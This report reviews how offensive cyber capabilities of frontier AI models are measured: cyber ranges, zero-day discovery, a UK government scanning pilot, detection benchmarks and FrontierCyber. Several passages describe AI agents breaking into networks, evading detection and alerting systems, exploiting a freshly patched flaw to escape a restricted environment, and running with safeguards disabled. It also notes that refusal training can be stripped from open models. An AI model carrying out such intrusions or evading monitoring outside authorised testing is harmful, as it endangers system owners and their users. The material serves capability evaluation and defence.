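The Last Ones had neither active defenders nor defensive tools. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent 15 hours on the network and GPT-6 Astra more than 42. A team would have had time to notice something, but we don't know whether it would have.

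Some evidence suggests that defenders would change the result. On Irregular's detection-evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. So GPT-6 Astra's advantage on Zero Energy probably didn't come from being harder to detect. Irregular also found that the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

This result and AISI's can both be true, because the two groups attacked different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy's software updates dated from before September 2026. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly on simulated machines. Zorz adds that the network is small, with no cloud services, no real users and nothing left over from old systems. That gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

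Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests probably need active defenders now that simpler settings are too easy for models. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A pass rate against a tired night shift would not be comparable to one against an expert team, so evaluators would have to report who was defending and with what tools.

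AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, because refusals would have lowered the score, as they did for Claude Fable 5 on Cybench. But the result doesn't show what the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. Governments still have reason to care about the unprotected version. AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skill, and anyone who downloads an open model can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

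### The transfer conditions for the two ranges

On the question of a planted route, Zero Energy fails the first transfer condition, because there was no such route. The setup error has to be judged separately:

| Condition | The Last Ones, planted route | Zero Energy, setup error |
|---|---|---|
| The test contains a cue | Yes | Yes |
| The system can use it | Plausible, but untested | Yes, during the test |
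| The scoring credits it | Yes | Yes |
| The system would have failed without it | Unknown | Unknown |
| The cue is missing in the setting of interest | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim |

For The Last Ones, the fifth condition mostly fails if the claim is about small, neglected networks, because an intruder would find familiar weaknesses there too. It holds if the claim is about large networks, which don't come with a prepared attack chain. Even then, the comparison with the detectors is loose, because a model that recognizes the cues on a range still has to break in.

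Zero Energy does not meet the fifth condition if the claim is about an attacker who already has similar access inside the network, because the models' head start is then part of the situation the claim describes. If the claim is about breaking in from outside, Zero Energy meets the fifth condition and only the fourth remains open. AISI's planned test from outside the network would settle it.

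## Models searching for flaws in real software

Zero Energy had no planted route, but AISI still built the network for a test. Real software, such as a phone's operating system or a government website, wasn't written to test AI models, so no template separates the flawed parts of the code from the safe ones. If a model finds a flaw there that nobody had reported, and a person or a working attack confirms it, the answer can't have come from a suite's cues or a published solution. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day while the software's makers don't know about it. Zero-days are the best outside check on benchmark scores, but finding one proves only that a model can find a flaw of that kind, not how often it would.

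### Why the flaw has to be new

A model may have memorized known flaws in real code. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 132 known vulnerabilities that hides which software each one comes from. When the researchers restored the software's identity for 20 of them, the agents' success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since knowing what a program is for makes it easier to see where it goes wrong. But the agents may also have memorized reports of the flaws.

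Planting new flaws in open-source code has a similar problem, because the model may remember the original code. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 this way, and Pogorelec reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original can look for what changed, which is easier than recognising a flaw. In some of these runs, though, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made.

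Agents sometimes find new flaws while looking for old ones. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives agents a type of flaw and some source files, and they must produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability. Its runs also turned up two unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, which no answer key could have supplied. The benchmark can detect such cases because the input still crashes the fully patched version. The researchers developed one of the crashes into an attack that runs arbitrary code, and Chrome's reward programme paid $20,000 for it.

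### Nine government organisations and 407 findings

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger search. In a 2026 pilot, nine UK government organisations used frontier models to scan their public code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It held weekly in-person hackathons for a month, gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools.

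One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent challenged the work of the one before. One agent, for example, downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the remaining false alarms.

Another team first ran conventional scanners, including Semgrep, a static analyser that matches patterns in code. A model then read the source code, using the scanners' results as leads. In later stages, models combined separate findings into possible attack paths and checked which were viable. A third team had audited hundreds of services and turned what it learned into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude.

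The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let attackers bypass logins, expose data or run their own code. The departments have fixed all the critical ones, and they found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models' tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

One flaw was in an old automated workflow that supported an important digital service. The workflow started whenever somebody commented on a proposed code change, and it inserted text from the comment into a step that could execute it. An outsider could therefore put code in a comment and have the government's automation run it. GitHub, which hosts the code, normally restricts changes proposed by unknown contributors, but the restriction didn't apply because a comment triggered the workflow. An attacker might then have stolen access tokens and tampered with the repository.

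The centre's main lesson is that "architecture matters the most". The teams got their best results by giving models narrow jobs within a structured process, and the choice of model mattered less. They drew this lesson from experience, not an experiment, and the published account doesn't compare two set-ups, or two models, on the same code.

### What the count leaves out

The 407 findings include weaknesses that departments already understood and had measures to contain. Fewer than 407 were therefore new, but the centre doesn't say how many.

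The centre also doesn't report how many candidates people rejected, and without that number nobody can calculate the pilot's precision. The number matters for the same reason that flag rates matter on function-level tests. The centre does report that agents produced candidates far faster than people could check them, and that poorly scoped runs wasted tokens on low-value targets.

The £13,000 also leaves out the cost of people's time. If checking took an average of one hour per finding, it would add about ten working weeks. According to the centre, the best findings relied heavily on human expertise to break down the problem and supply context. Conventional scanners may also have contributed more than the models to some findings, and the count doesn't separate their contributions.

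Missed flaws are the hardest part to measure, because nobody has a list of all the flaws in the code. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method could help here. Suppose two teams search the same repositories independently. If they find *n₁* and *n₂* flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

In an invented example, one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 flaws. The teams found 50 distinct flaws between them, so they probably missed about 10. The true number is likely to be higher, because two teams using similar models tend to miss the same difficult flaws, but a rough lower estimate would be more useful than none. The centre's planned second phase, with more departments, more models and closed-source code, would be a good opportunity to try this.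 Models are also much less likely to have memorised code that was never public.

### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI compared methods on a single target in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a two-week search of a staging copy of its research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live version but no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

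The first method was to have a coding agent review the source code. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems. An experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already guarded against some of the rest. Sorting through the reports took so long that this method used the most human time overall.

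The other two methods let a model act on the running platform, either alone or with a security researcher approving each action. Both found the same non-obvious misconfiguration, which let an ordinary user reach other users' data through a chain of five steps. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used under £1,000.

An agent that tries an attack on a live system learns whether it works, whereas a source-code reviewer can report a flaw without testing it. This probably explains much of the difference in false positives.

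Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's staging platform had monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system raised no alarm about the autonomous agent. A more advanced one flagged some of its behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume other credentials. The exercise didn't test whether defenders could have stopped the agent.

### Eleven tools on the same projects

Neither exercise measured missed flaws or false alarms. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both, using separate sets of code, in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. They tested five specialised tools built around language models, four traditional analysers and two general coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both agents had internet search turned off.

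The researchers measured recall on 265 known flaws in real C, C++ and Java projects. They measured false alarms by running the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including Jenkins, Vim and several areas of the Linux kernel. The table adds up the paper's results for six of the tools. For the specialised tools, RepoAudit and IRIS, it shows the results with GPT-5.4. Each of these two supports only some of the languages and flaw types.

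| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | Warnings on current code | Share of checked warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 44 | 20% |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 131 | 79% |
| IRIS | – | 33 of 105 | 268 | 79% |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | – | 453 | 95% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 6,874 | 85% |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 of 155 | 1,008 | 86% |

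The two agents found far more of the known flaws than the traditional analysers did. Overall recall was 72% for Claude Code and 62% for Codex. On current code, Claude Code raised three times as many warnings as Codex, but only about 28 of them were correct, compared with about 35 of Codex's. Codex used its tools 32 times per reported warning and Claude Code 21 times, so Codex may have checked possible flaws more thoroughly.

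These results differ sharply from those of the function-level tests, where GPT-5.2 flagged 88% of the functions it was given. In the Linux network drivers, which have nearly four million lines of code, Codex raised three warnings about memory used after its release, and all three counted as correct. The drivers could still contain many more such flaws, since Codex had found only 10 of the 25 known flaws of this type.

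The study's results call for caution because Li and colleagues used Codex to judge whether each warning was correct, including its own. People checked 621 of these verdicts and agreed with 94% of them. The sample included up to five warnings judged correct and five judged false for each tool and repository, so it should have covered most of Codex's 44 warnings. But the overall agreement rate doesn't show whether Codex judged its own warnings more leniently than those of other tools. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

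The recall figures may be too high, because reports and fixes for the known flaws were public before the test. The researchers read the agents' sessions and found none openly relying on them, but a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it, as with remembered solutions in hacking challenges. Memorization is less of a concern for the 24 current projects, because 21 of the versions came out after the models' reported training cutoffs, although much of the code in them is older.

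### Where the errors came from

The most common error across all the tools was to treat harmless code as relevant to security. It caused 3,734 (63%) of the 5,896 false alarms that the researchers classified. In one case, the variable name `new` misled a language model into treating the variable as a pointer to newly allocated memory and warning that it might be empty. Names also misled the learned detectors, but there they led to correct answers by luck.

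Another 15% of the false alarms came from failing to follow the program from one function to the next. In one case, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a Linux function that could stop early without releasing memory. The function that called it released the memory, so there was no leak.

The agents usually missed flaws because they never looked in the right place. One missed leak, in a file of more than 17,000 lines, involved a project-specific function, `nlmsg_new`, that neither agent recognised as reserving memory. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. A missed flaw is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have understood it.

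The study also includes a controlled comparison, which the government pilot lacked. RepoAudit and Codex both used GPT-5.4, but RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws and Codex found 66. RepoAudit has the model describe possible paths through the code in a fixed format, then applies set rules, while Codex can explore freely. Changing the model inside a specialised tool affected recall much less. IRIS found 43 Java flaws with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, though it raised far fewer warnings with the newer model.

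This supports the centre's claim about set-up more than its preference for structure, because the general agents, which had the fewest constraints, did best. A rigid process can prevent a good model from using its ability, so the benefit of structure probably depends on which decisions are left to the model.

### FrontierCyber

An attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that tests whether models can do both on real phones, databases and other software, with their normal defences in place where the setting allows. Each challenge sets the model's starting access and its goal, such as reading a protected file, but lets the model choose its route. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag task, and experts review the route where it needs interpretation.

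With no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or even whether it has a solution. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the software and how closely people have already examined it. Irregular gives these success rates for two OpenAI models on the same version of the benchmark:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
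| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol in every difficulty band except Elite, where neither model solved anything. The bands are less convincing, because success should fall as difficulty rises if the predicted difficulties are accurate. Instead, Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The overall difference between the models is therefore more reliable than any claim about how hard a challenge either can solve.

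In one case, Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used database system and used it to run its own code on the server. In another, it took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Irregular is withholding technical details until the software's makers can fix the problems, so outsiders can't yet check these cases. Irregular did the work with OpenAI, whose model it was testing.

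Not every solved challenge involved an unknown flaw. Some use old software versions with known vulnerabilities, which Irregular marks separately, and others can become easier during the test period. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge in which Sol had to escape from a restricted environment. Sol searched the software's public code and found a fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the run began. It worked out what the fix was for, built an attack on the unfixed version, and reached the flag five hours after the merge. The fixed version came out four days later.

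A benchmark that measures only discovery should exclude that pass, but the pass still counts in full as evidence of danger, because an attacker could have read the same fix and attacked real users during those four days.

Such changes also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in the earlier report and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later one. New challenges, newly public flaws or chance could each explain part of the rise. Irregular accepts comparisons only between models tested on the same version at the same time.

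OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for Astra also refers to real discoveries. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that the level applies when a model can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems. FrontierCyber tests that ability almost directly. The results only partly fit the definition, because Astra found zero-days in several kinds of widely used software but failed most Hard challenges and all Elite ones.

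### Whether leaders on synthetic tests lead here too

If high scores on synthetic tests came mainly from cues, they should be a poor guide to results on real systems. For current models, the best comparison is between FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own set of simulated attacks with many stages. The table uses the later results for Sol, and those for the open model GLM-5.2 come from Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026):

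| Model | CyScenarioBench, average success | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 86 of 226 solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 34 of 226 solved |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | None solved |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, and Zero Energy also put Astra ahead of Sol. But the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The models also differ in general ability, so a better model could lead on both tests even if its synthetic score were somewhat inflated. GPT-5.5 adds a little more evidence, because it was slightly behind Sol on the simulated attacks and had already found the most severe flaws that Sol later found on FrontierCyber.

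Easier synthetic tests separate the models less well. On Irregular's short exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%, a much smaller gap than on FrontierCyber. The order even reverses when counting the short exercises that a model solved at least once. Sol solved all 22 in the earlier report and Astra solved 20 of 22 in the later one, though the two reports may have allowed different numbers of attempts. Comparisons are also limited for GLM-5.2, which scored zero on FrontierCyber. That score doesn't measure how far behind the model is on real systems, though AISI placed it only four to seven months behind the frontier on AISI's own tasks and ranges.

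The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview is less clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can build attacks on known flaws, so they are weaker evidence of its ability to find new ones. After some companies had begun using Mythos Preview, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. Those companies also had access to up to $100 million in model credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

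The widely used program curl is a harder test, because other AI tools had reportedly already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one new low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. There may have been little left to find, so this result doesn't show that the model was weak. The number of discoveries is a poor way to rank models because it depends on who searched the code before.

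Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores for five more models: 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and zero for both Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Running these five models, Astra and Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber would be a much better test of whether the two benchmarks agree. Mythos Preview and Sol would be the most informative pair because they have nearly equal synthetic scores and come from different developers.
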